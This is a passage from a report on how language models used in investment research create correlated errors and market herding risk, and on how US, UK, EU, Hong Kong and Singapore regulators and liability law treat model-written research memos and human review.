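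Other work on the same outages is more favourable to the tools. Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of SMU in Singapore tracked trading during the outages, and Xiaoxue He lists their paper among those that found individual investors trade on better information with AI. Both findings can be true, because each investor can make better decisions while the mistakes that remain become more alike across investors.

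*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models this trade-off. As more investors adopt the tools, prices at first reflect information faster, but the shared errors grow until they outweigh the gain. The data fit that pattern to some extent. Prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, and among the companies most exposed to ChatGPT, the gain in speed peaked about ten and a half months after its launch. A peak in such a short history could have other causes, including new competitors to ChatGPT that the exposure measure would not capture. In related work that Zhang summarises, J. Wang found that a larger share of orders in hard-to-read companies were on the same side of the market after the launch.

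CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?*, a summary of research on US stocks from November 2021 to November 2023, reports that after ChatGPT's launch, volatility fell and trading became easier for companies with a lot of public information, with little or no change for the others. This evidence is weaker than the outage studies because the period before the launch includes most of 2022, when the market fell and volatility was high for other reasons. Still, like the outage data, it suggests that AI tools do the most good, or the least harm, where there is plenty to read. A fund that uses models to cover small companies with little news will therefore probably share more of its mistakes with other firms.

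### Which models trade, and what makes them sell

Counting how many models firms use can mislead a regulator about the risk of shared mistakes, because one model can place most of the orders. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with 15 trading agents, five each from the small open models Llama, Qwen and Mistral, and changed only the wording of company announcements. When a layoff announcement came with explanations instead of bare facts, Mistral agents traded on 74.7% of their opportunities, up from 14.0%. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were only a third of the agents. Across all agents, orders went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

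Rewording an announcement about raising money had an even larger effect on which models traded, but the changes offset each other, so net orders barely moved. In a larger follow-up with six other events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts again changed which models traded, though which of them gained depended on the event and the wording. The models are small and old, and the prices were artificial, but the point about counting does not depend on that. In Zhang's ledger, Claude supplied 44% of the three models' calls, and Zhang had asked all three about the same stocks.

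Shared opinions may also matter less for crashes than shared rules. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage money for many clients. The agents form views, but they also follow automatic safety rules, such as selling when volatility rises or when a client's losses pass 15%. Kohli set the correlation between different providers' views at 0.48, as implied by Ross and colleagues' figures, and assumed that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from the client's own circumstances. With one provider handling about 80% of chatbot use, as in September 2026, the agents behave like about 2.0 independent investors, however many agents there are. Splitting use evenly among many providers would raise that only to 3.5.

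Yet in the simulation, spreading clients across more providers did not reduce the worst market-wide sell-offs. Those happened when agents applied similar safety rules at the same moment. Varying the rules' thresholds, spreading sales over several days and limiting how much agents could trade at once cut the worst sell-offs by 63%, with no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli disagrees with Ross and colleagues partly because their simulated markets are built differently. Kohli's agents keep a fixed target for how much each client holds in shares, and their views cause only small shifts around it, mostly from one share to another. A common view could therefore hardly cause a general sell-off. Ross and colleagues' market has only one share, so a common view moves the whole market up or down. Zhang's ledger suggests that real models share a lean towards buying, which would put real markets somewhere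 between the two simulations. If that lean reversed in many firms at once, Kohli's model would probably understate the damage.

### Depending on the same few providers

Supervisors have been concerned about herding and concentration for some time. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", according to *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Concentration is a separate problem from correlated errors, because if one provider fails, everyone who depends on it loses the service at once, even if its answers were perfect. The ChatGPT outages were small examples. Kohli cites a 2025 estimate that three providers received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models.

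The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react the same way under stress, and that reliance on a few providers could turn one provider's failure into a system-wide problem. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, named concentration and dependence on outside suppliers among the main risks in a March 2025 report.

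In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities across the major economies, said that official monitoring of AI was "still at an early stage". Authorities lack data and shared definitions. The board's full report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), proposes indicators they could collect and includes a case study on tracking reliance on outside AI providers. It describes this reliance and correlations between markets as "particularly difficult to monitor", because the data are limited and the systems are opaque and keep changing. The blog post *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* (elmerdata) reports that the board followed up with a document on sound practices in June 2026.

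Authorities are clearer about shared providers than about shared errors. An authority can ask a bank which companies supply its models and whether it could switch suppliers, but none has published an estimate of ρ for the models used by the firms it supervises.

### What one firm can measure and do

A fund can estimate ρ for its own models from planted errors like those it uses to test reviewers. Suppose two checking models each miss 20 of 100 planted errors. If they erred independently, both would miss about four. If both miss 15, the second model caught only five of the first one's 20 misses, and

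ρ = (0.15 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.69,

which makes the pair worth about 1.2 independent models. For buy and sell calls, the fund should log every hold as well, so that it does not lose the disagreements that Zhang's calculation left out.

Correlation does not capture every error the models share. If every model overstates every company's margin by two points, their average answer is also two points too high, but correlation does not reveal this because it measures only how errors vary around their average. A fund therefore also needs to check the average error and, for stock picks, compare the share of buy calls with the share of stocks that rose.

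Giving the second model different documents will probably help more than choosing a model from a different company. A checker that receives the pump maker's press release and the first model's memo will tend to confirm the memo. One that receives only the notes to the accounts, and is asked to list anything that threatens next year's sales, at least has a chance of finding the lost customer. For the same reason, a person who has spoken to the company's customers is probably a better check than a third model. Funds should also find out whether their data suppliers use a model to summarise filings and calls, because two different models that work from the same faulty summary will share its mistake.

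Agreement between models is a poor reason to buy more. In Zhang's data, a fund that bought $500,000 of a stock each time Claude made a buy call and never sold would have spent $544 million and lost $64 million by the end of the period. If it had held at most five such purchases of any one stock, it would have spent $54.5 million and lost $0.4 million. The limit reduced the amount at stake when the autumn sell-off came, but it did not improve the calls.

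For automatic selling rules, Kohli's results suggest choosing thresholds that differ from the industry's standard ones and spreading large sales over several days. Both steps help the fund itself, because it avoids selling at the same time as everyone else. The benefit to a fund of picking a less popular model is less clear. Ross and colleagues point out that each firm wants the most capable model it can get, even if the market would be safer with more variety. A portfolio manager has no duty to make the market more diverse, and clients would not want their manager to use a worse tool.

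### What only a supervisor can see, and whether it has happened

No fund knows how many others acted on the same advice, but a supervisor could in principle find out. Kohli proposes an index built from the total orders that AI agents place, public share returns and an estimate of how far orders move prices. Across 240 simulated economies, the index explained 56% of the variation in how bad the next sell-off was, compared with 12% for a measure of how similar the agents' views were and none for a measure of provider concentration. Firms could supply the totals through a cryptographic method that adds up their figures without revealing any one firm's. The index has never been used on real orders, and firms would have to label which of their orders came from an AI agent, which is hard to define when a person approves the trade.

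Existing records do not contain that label. Supervisors can see who ordered what and when in US order audit trails, but Ren and colleagues point out that the trails can no longer show why an order was placed if an agent placed it. Li and Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that a useful label would also name the model behind each order, because a list of the models that firms have installed gives little information about which ones are trading.

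Nobody has traced a real market episode to shared language models. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by language model agents. The well-documented cases of investors selling together are older and involved simpler technology. In October 1987, funds managing $60 billion to $90 billion followed similar formulas for selling as prices fell, and a handful of institutions made a large share of the sales. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings sold at the same time. In May 2010, automated trading helped briefly erase nearly $1 trillion of US share value. Investigators could explain the 1987 selling because the formulas were known and the sellers were few enough to identify.

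The market fall in the autumn of 2026 would be much harder to explain. Between 7 October and 20 November, the Nasdaq-100 fell 19.7% and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 47.1%. By then, the share of buy calls had dropped far for only one of Zhang's three models, DeepSeek. If many investors had been following similar calls, the models' shared optimism might have helped push prices up beforehand and delayed some of the selling. But neither one person's ledger nor any public record shows how much money followed such advice.

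## What regulators ask of firms that use model-written research

Regulators in most large financial centres expect a person to oversee what AI produces, but almost none ask a firm to show that this person catches errors. American banks have had detailed guidance on models since 2011, but its April 2026 replacement excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The guidance never bound fund managers directly, and they follow more general compliance rules. Hong Kong's securities regulator comes closest to addressing the research memo itself, because it names investment research and requires a person to check the facts before a client sees them.

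### How a bank manages model risk

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Banks use "model" more broadly than the rest of this report does, to include credit scores, pricing formulas and other programs that turn data into estimates. Their routine for managing model risk also works for language models, and a fund can adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

The bank starts with an inventory of each model's purpose, owner, version, data and known limits. For language models, listing uses makes more sense, because the same model may sort filings, draft memos and score earnings calls, and it can do one of these well and another badly. The inventory should include models inside products the firm buys, such as a data terminal that summarises filings.

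The bank then ranks the entries by inherent risk and materiality so that it can test the important ones hardest. Under the current American guidance, which the law firm Orrick compares with the old in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a model's inherent risk depends on its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its materiality depends on how heavily the business relies on it and for what. A tool that drafts the pump maker's memo ranks high because the memo may lead to a purchase, while one that corrects the memo's grammar ranks low.

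Human review can distort this ranking. A fund may be tempted to put its memo writer in the low-risk group because an analyst checks every memo, but that is safe only if the analyst finds the errors:

errors that get through = errors per memo × (1 − detection rate).

Luo and colleagues found 0.74 refuted claims per memo. If reviewers catch 35% of them, about 0.48 per memo get through. It is safer to rank the risk of each use as if nobody reviewed the output, and to lower the rank only after measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

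The next step is validation, in which people independent of the builders test whether the model is fit for its use. They check whether the design could work at all. For a model that writes memos, this includes checking that it receives the notes to the accounts and not just the press release. They also check outputs against the facts, for example by comparing a memo's figures with the filing or a signal's picks with their later returns. Anyone at a fund can do both checks, even though nobody there can inspect the inner workings of GPT or Claude in much depth.

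The guidance also calls for effective challenge, meaning critical review by informed people who have the standing to force changes, because validation is of little use if nobody acts on it. An analyst may discover that the model regularly omits lost customers from its memos. If the portfolio manager likes the tool and nobody else can restrict it, the analyst knows about the problem but cannot force a change.

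After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because suppliers update models and companies change how they report. Small samples can easily miss a rise in errors. Suppose 40% of a fund's memos contained an error at launch, as in Luo and colleagues' study, and an update raises the share to 50%. A check of 50 memos has only about a 30% chance of detecting the change, while a check of 200 has about an 80% chance.

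Bought-in models go through the same steps as far as possible. Suppliers rarely reveal how they built a model, and the American agencies accept that a bank may be unable to validate it fully. According to Orrick, the agencies still think the principles apply, and they expect a bank to document, justify and evaluate any changes it makes to a supplier's model. A fund's most important customisation is probably the instructions and documents it gives a commercial model, and it can test those itself.

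### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's letter. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), the guidance grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks relied on models that understated how closely losses would move together and few people challenged those models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

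SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but according to the same article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Banks spent heavily on regular validation, documentation and separate model risk departments. Industry groups complained that examiners applied the guidance more strictly than its drafters had intended, especially at small banks.

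The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) announce the same text. The table draws mostly on Orrick's comparison.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Those with $1 billion or more in assets | Those with more than $30 billion, and smaller ones with unusual model risk |
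| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and standing |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisation chart |
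| Overrides by staff | Banks should analyse them | No detailed discussion |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Left out as "novel and rapidly evolving" |
| Consequence of ignoring it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

A footnote limits the exclusion in the last row by preserving the agencies' power to act when poor model risk management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. A language model that writes a bank's memos might have fallen outside the text even without the exclusion, because the new definition of a model covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a memo is mostly prose. A language model that scores earnings calls from 0 to 1 fits the definition better, but the exclusion covers it too.

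Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means for banks. The American Banker article supports dropping a framework that did not fit language models but criticizes the agencies for not replacing it. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion piece, argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it changes too fast for fixed rules, and that banks still have to govern it. Orrick likewise advises banks to rely on their broader risk management. That is probably the right reading, since a bank that bought shares based on an unchecked memo could hardly defend itself by saying the framework didn't cover the model that wrote it.

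In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk, and in particular about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that this was still only planned and that such a request imposes no new rules. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. It may cover similar ground to their March 2021 request, which asked how institutions used AI, which controls were appropriate, and what made AI hard to develop and manage, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021).

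### The OCC's framework for examiners

In the meantime, one of the three agencies, the OCC, issued a framework on 4 November for its examiners to use when reviewing banks' generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology because an executive order in September required federal agencies to use that term for AI.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It advises examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a system's failure, the authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it than to how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. A bank could use this example to put its memo-writing model in a low risk tier, even though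 a draft that an analyst passes on unchecked has much the same effect as an order if a trade follows.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out two ways for people to supervise. With a "human in the loop", someone reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a "human on the loop", someone monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. An examiner could ask whether a person with ten memos and one day to review them has that practical ability. The summary also mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A model could get 98% of the figures in its memos right and still do badly on rare events if it sometimes omitted a company's largest lost customer.

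The OCC's framework is only advice to examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The agency also disclosed that AI had helped prepare the framework and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved the result. If a bank made the same disclosure about its own work, an examiner would still need to ask what the person had checked.

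*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve ask banks about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations. They also ask how banks organise human review, but don't prescribe a method. *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), from the law firm Goodwin, quotes the OCC as expecting that banks may use generative AI more for material financial decisions, and warning that methods of validating such systems are still developing. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September.

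Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank formally. The senator's concern was mainly cybersecurity, but the same limits would apply to an examiner who thought a bank's analysts were approving memos without reading them.

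### What binds a fund manager

None of this guidance was written for investment advisers, the legal category that includes most American fund managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises them under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Some advisers follow SR 11-7 anyway, because a bank owns them or because large clients ask about model risk, but independent hedge funds have never had to.

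The most important rule here is the SEC's compliance rule, 206(4)-7, which requires an adviser to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act, appoint a chief compliance officer, and review every year whether the policies are adequate and how effectively the firm carries them out. The rule does not mention AI. In 2023 the SEC added a requirement to document the annual review, but a federal appeals court struck that requirement down in 2024 along with a wider package of rules on private funds. Most firms still write up the review, since they would otherwise have little to show an examiner.

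The rule is meant to prevent breaches of the law, which limits what it can do for research. A wrong margin in an internal memo is not in itself a breach, although acting carelessly on it may conflict with an adviser's fiduciary duty to its clients. An annual review could therefore show that everyone followed the AI policy without showing how many memos were wrong.

A 2023 SEC proposal on predictive data analytics would not have filled this gap. It would have required advisers and brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that they use with investors, such as an app that steers customers towards the firm's own products. The technology's accuracy was a side issue. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Proskauer's *Five Considerations for Advisers Implementing AI in Investment Decisions* (2026) expects examiners to focus instead on the duty of care, asking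 whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised the tool.

To prepare for such questions, Proskauer advises that investment staff should be able to explain what a tool does, which information it relies on and when to discount or overrule it. The firm should record the tool's intended uses, so that one bought for summarising news does not end up rating stocks without anyone deciding that it should. It should also decide which AI outputs are records it must legally keep, and find out whether a supplier's training data could contain inside information. Proskauer also stresses that the law has no separate standard for AI tools. An adviser therefore has considerable freedom in how it reviews memos, but little official guidance on whether its review is adequate.

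### The SEC's examination priorities

Each year the SEC's Division of Examinations publishes the topics its examiners will focus on. The list creates no new duties, but firms read it closely because examiners can refer what they find to the enforcement staff. For the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, the division planned to examine whether firms described their AI accurately and had policies to supervise it in areas such as trading and portfolio management. The law firm Goodwin went further than the priorities in its interpretation, advising clients to be ready to show how they evaluate tools before using them, check outputs for accuracy and keep people in charge of important decisions.

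The SEC (2026) published its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 on 23 October 2026. The main subjects include advisers' investment recommendations, compliance programs and emerging technologies. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that fee conflicts and AI-powered cyberattacks are prominent. *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) says the emphasis has moved from what firms claim about their own AI to how they defend against other people's AI, such as a faked voicemail from the chief executive ordering a payment. Examiners may therefore ask fewer questions about AI in research this year, though the SEC says its list is not exhaustive.

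Hunter also reports that examiners will use AI to supplement rather than replace their own judgment. That could matter more to a fund than the list of topics, because software can compare thousands of approval records with trading dates, which a small team could not do, and would quickly find a reviewer who approved 30 memos in an hour.

The SEC will examine few funds in any given year. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), a post on a small, sardonic website, reports that the SEC's budget request projects examining about 11% of advisers, down from 15%. If the figure is right and the SEC chose firms at random, an adviser would wait nine years on average between examinations. In practice the SEC picks riskier and never-examined firms first, so a low-risk, established fund might wait longer.

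Examiners can question a firm's human review more effectively using its statements to clients than using any AI policy. If a fund states in its brochure that analysts verify everything a model writes, examiners can ask for evidence. A fund that promises nothing about review is harder to question, which gives firms a reason to keep their statements about it vague.

### Brokers and published research

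Research that a broker publishes faces stricter rules than a fund's internal memo. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises brokerage firms, and its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have written procedures and qualified people to supervise its business. A qualified principal or supervisory analyst must approve a research report before the firm distributes it to retail investors. SEC rules also require the analyst to certify that the report reflects the analyst's personal views, which is hard to certify if a model formed them.

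FINRA reminded firms in June 2024, in Regulatory Notice 24-09, that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. If a firm uses generative AI for supervision, such as screening employees' emails, its procedures should address model risk management and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests, but does not require, that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track model versions, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias.

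Rule 3120 may be more useful for finding out whether review works. It requires a broker to test and verify its supervisory procedures, and to give senior management a yearly report of the results and any significant exceptions. A broker could comply by checking that a supervisor approved every report, though this would reveal nothing about errors. The rule also doesn't prohibit a broker from planting errors in draft reports and presenting the detection rate.

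### Rules in other countries

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, set out its principles in SS1/23, a statement in effect since May 2024 that applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes memos fits it more easily than it fits the American definition. The PRA also expects banks to document and review staff adjustments to a model's output, including overrides, a subject that the American agencies have mostly dropped. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how investment firms behave, has said that it does not plan special rules for AI and relies on existing duties, including the personal accountability of senior managers.

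ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, published a statement in May 2024 on the use of AI in services to retail investors. It warned that firms and clients may rely too much on AI and neglect human judgment. It told firms to control the information that goes into AI tools, check what reaches clients, and keep records. The statement interprets existing law and does not deal with an institutional fund's internal memos.

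The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this bias and can disregard or reverse the system's output. But the only financial uses the Act lists as high-risk are judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, so Article 14 does not apply to investment research. The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, and the Parliament and the member states have backed that date.

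Article 14 also emphasizes awareness of automation bias over results. A training course could make every reviewer aware of the bias, but the experiments on puzzles and loans give little reason to expect that awareness alone would help them catch more errors.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024. It classes the use of a model to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients as high-risk. The firm must validate the model, monitor it, test whether its answers change when someone rewords the prompt, and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before passing it on. The evidence on memos supports measures close to those last two. The high-risk label covers research for clients, so it may not apply to a memo that only the portfolio manager reads.

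Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed AI guidelines in November 2025 that would cover all financial institutions. As in model risk management, firms would list their uses of AI, rank them, and then apply controls such as testing, human oversight and monitoring. The ranking would depend partly on how much a firm relies on the AI, so a memo that reviewers usually accept would rank higher.

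| Rule or statement | Who must follow it | Human review | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Nobody strictly; leaves out generative AI | Effective challenge | Validation of the model, not of the reviewer |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Advice to examiners | Review before use, or monitoring with a practical ability to step in | Examiners may look for evidence that controls keep working |
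| SEC compliance rule | Registered investment advisers | Not mentioned | Yearly review of how effectively the firm carries out its policies |
| FINRA rules 3110 and 3120 | US brokers | Supervision, and approval of research for retail investors | Yearly testing of supervisory procedures |
| PRA SS1/23 | UK banks with approved capital models | Independent validation, and review of staff adjustments | Records and reasons for adjustments |
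| ESMA statement, 2024 | EU firms serving retail investors | Controls against relying too much on AI | Checks on information sent to clients |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, which exclude investment research | Overseers can recognise automation bias and reverse outputs | None for individual reviewers |
| SFC circular, 2024 | Firms licensed in Hong Kong | A person checks client research for factual accuracy | Validation of the model, not of the reviewer |
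| MAS proposal, 2025 | All financial institutions in Singapore | Oversight in proportion to risk | Testing and monitoring of the AI |

### What firms have in place

Many firms do not yet meet even the modest expectations in these documents. InvestmentNews' *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (2026) reports a survey of investment advisers by the Investment Adviser Association, a trade body, and the consultants ACA Group and Yuter Compliance Consulting. In the survey, 85% of respondents named AI as the year's hottest compliance topic, up from 57% in 2025.

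| What firms have done | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Adopted policies on employees' use of AI | 86% |
| Kept an inventory of approved AI tools | 86% |
| Increased compliance testing related to AI in the past year | 72% |
| Set up an AI governance committee | 59% |
| Adopted formal policies on human oversight of AI outputs | 48% |
| Adopted procedures to test outputs before they reach clients | 37% |
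| Adopted policies on third parties' use of AI | 30% |
| Updated incident plans to cover AI failures | 14% |

Since 86% of firms have an AI policy and 48% have one on human oversight, at least 38% have rules about who may use AI but no formal policy on checking its output. They have mostly started with the model inventory, which is the first step of model risk management and the easiest to show an examiner.

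The 37% figure is less alarming than it looks. About 80% of firms use AI, but 70% allow it only for internal work, such as drafting or summarising research, and just 10% allow it to deal with clients or other outsiders. A firm that keeps AI internal may reasonably see no need for a procedure for outputs that reach clients. But a mistake in an internal memo can still lead to a losing position for a client who never sees the memo.

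Compliance officers describe their own programs in a survey like this, so their answers probably make the industry look better than it is. A formal policy may also be worse than an informal habit that people follow. A partner at a three-person fund who always reads the filing first reviews research better than a large firm with an untested policy, even if the fund has no policy at all. Limited resources are another problem. Of the chief compliance officers surveyed, 60% hold at least one other executive post, and at 45% of firms the compliance department has between two and five people. Few of them could run the 170 planted errors before and after a change that a firm needs to measure an improvement reliably.

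Thin oversight is not limited to advisers. The first American Banker article cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which close to three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

### Evidence that a review works

An examiner can check whether a firm has a review policy, whether staff followed it, or whether following it caught errors. Policies and committee minutes are enough for the first check, and approval logs are usually enough for the second, but the third requires knowing which memos were wrong.

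The American guidance of 2011 came closest to asking for that. Banks were to examine why staff overrode a model and track how the overrides turned out. Overrides that consistently improved on the model's results were a sign that it needed rebuilding. The 2026 text leaves this out, and Orrick lists override analysis among the details the agencies removed. Even under the 2011 guidance, override records would not have shown the wrong outputs that staff accepted.

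The SEC's compliance rule and FINRA's rule 3120 require firms to review whether their procedures work, but only procedures for preventing rule violations, and a firm can comply by checking a sample of signatures. The OCC's framework mentions evidence that controls continue to operate effectively. The share of errors that reviewers catch would fit that description well, but banks do not have to produce that figure. Hong Kong rightly requires a person to check facts, but does not ask firms how often that person finds errors.

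Regulators have good reasons for not requiring a detection rate, the share of planted errors that a firm's reviewers catch. The rate depends on how hard the errors are to spot, so a firm could reach 90% by planting obvious ones, and rates from different firms would not be comparable. Fixed tests would also become outdated quickly as models improve, and would burden small advisers most. An examiner could avoid most of these problems by asking when the firm last tested its reviewers, what they missed, and what the firm changed afterwards.

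Firms have a reason to avoid the test because it creates a record. A memo stating that reviewers missed 26 of 40 planted errors would look bad in an examination or a lawsuit, and a firm that never tests its reviewers has no such memo. Regulators could weaken that incentive by promising to treat a firm that honestly records a poor result and then makes changes more leniently than a firm that never tests. None of the rules and statements compared here makes that promise.

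A compliance officer who wants to go further can use the annual review that the SEC already requires. The officer could report how many memos the firm sampled, how many had errors after sign-off, which types of planted error reviewers missed, and whether the firm then cut workloads or changed its tools. This would take two or three pages, and the figures would also help the firm decide whether the memo-writing model belongs in the low-risk group.

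## Who is responsible, and who pays, when a model-based investment goes wrong

When a fund loses money because of a bad memo, its investors usually bear the loss. They can recover it from the firm if they prove that someone there was careless or misled them, but many contracts require proof of something worse than ordinary carelessness. The analyst who approved the memo seldom pays anything, and the company that supplied the model rarely pays more than a year's fees. In the best-known cases, regulators have punished people for hiding an error, failing to fix a known weakness or making false claims about their technology, rather than for the error itself.

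### One invented figure and a $14 million loss

Suppose the model that reads the pump maker's filing writes that the company has a $900 million order backlog, a number that appears in none of the documents. The analyst approves the memo, and the portfolio manager buys $40 million of the shares for a pension fund's account. Four months later, the company reports that sales have dropped because its largest customer left. The shares have fallen 35% and the market 10%, so the account has lost $14 million.

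The pension fund can't simply claim $14 million, because it has to show what would have happened without the invented figure. If the manager would have bought $15 million of the shares anyway and put the other $25 million in an index fund, the loss due to the error is

$25 million × (35% − 10%) = $6.25 million.

If the manager would have bought the same amount regardless of the analysis, the claim is worth nothing, even if the analyst was careless. The manager is the best witness on this point but works for the defendant.

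The table sets out the possible claims. The broker appears because the invented figure might have come from a broker's published report.

| Claim against | Duty | What the claimant or regulator must prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment firm | Reasonable care and skill, plus fiduciary duty in the US | Careless use of the model, which caused the loss | The process was sound; the contract limits liability |
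| Reviewer | Mainly to the employer, to do the job competently | Personal carelessness or dishonesty | The firm allowed no time to check |
| Senior manager in the UK | To take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's breaches | A breach by the firm in the manager's area, and missing steps | Sensible delegation and prompt action on warnings |
| Broker | To publish honest research and supervise it | For US securities fraud, knowledge or recklessness | An honest mistake; clients should do their own research |
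| Model's vendor | Whatever the contract promises | A broken promise or, without a contract, a duty of care | The customer agreed to check the output |

### What the firm owes its client

An American investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1963 in the Investment Advisers Act. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable investigation of the investment. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) argues that AI leaves the duty unchanged but may change how an adviser meets it. The adviser has to understand and keep monitoring the tool, and have a reasonable basis for relying on its output. After a failure, the adviser should identify the affected clients, correct the problem and document what it did.

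A firm can meet its duty of care and still make a mistake. If it had tested the model that writes its memos, used software to look up every figure and given analysts time to read the filing, it would have a good defence even if one invented number got through. The defence would be poor if the firm knew that four memos in ten contained a false claim and still asked each analyst to approve ten a day.

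The SEC can enforce an adviser's fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act without proving intent, because section 206(2) covers negligence, and without showing that a client lost money. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can sue under the Act only to cancel the contract and recover what they paid under it, not for damages. A pension fund seeking damages would therefore have to sue for breach of contract, or under state law for negligence or breach of fiduciary duty.

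The fund agreement may prevent investors from recovering a loss. Many agreements make the manager liable only for fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake, and let the manager charge legal costs to the fund. An analyst who missed one wrong figure in a memo of 54 claims was probably not grossly negligent, so investors can end up paying for both the loss and the manager's lawyers. However, a contract cannot remove an adviser's federal duty entirely, and the SEC objects to clauses that lead clients to believe they have given up rights they still have.

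Firms also defend themselves by pointing to their warnings. Bridgewater tells investors that its AI's output will inevitably contain some error, so an investor would have little basis for claiming that the firm hid this. But a firm that knows its tool makes mistakes has a stronger reason to check the output. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke doubts that a general statement that an investment firm "may use AI" is enough when AI plays a material role.

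Proskauer reports that the director of the SEC's investment management division asked in a December 2025 speech who is liable when AI output is wrong, and whether an AI agent might itself need to register. The director did not settle either question.

### When nobody at the firm was careless

Lawyers in England have more detailed guidance on AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that the Ministry of Justice supports, published a non-binding legal statement on harm from AI. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), the taskforce concluded that contract, negligence and product liability can deal with such harm without a special regime for AI.

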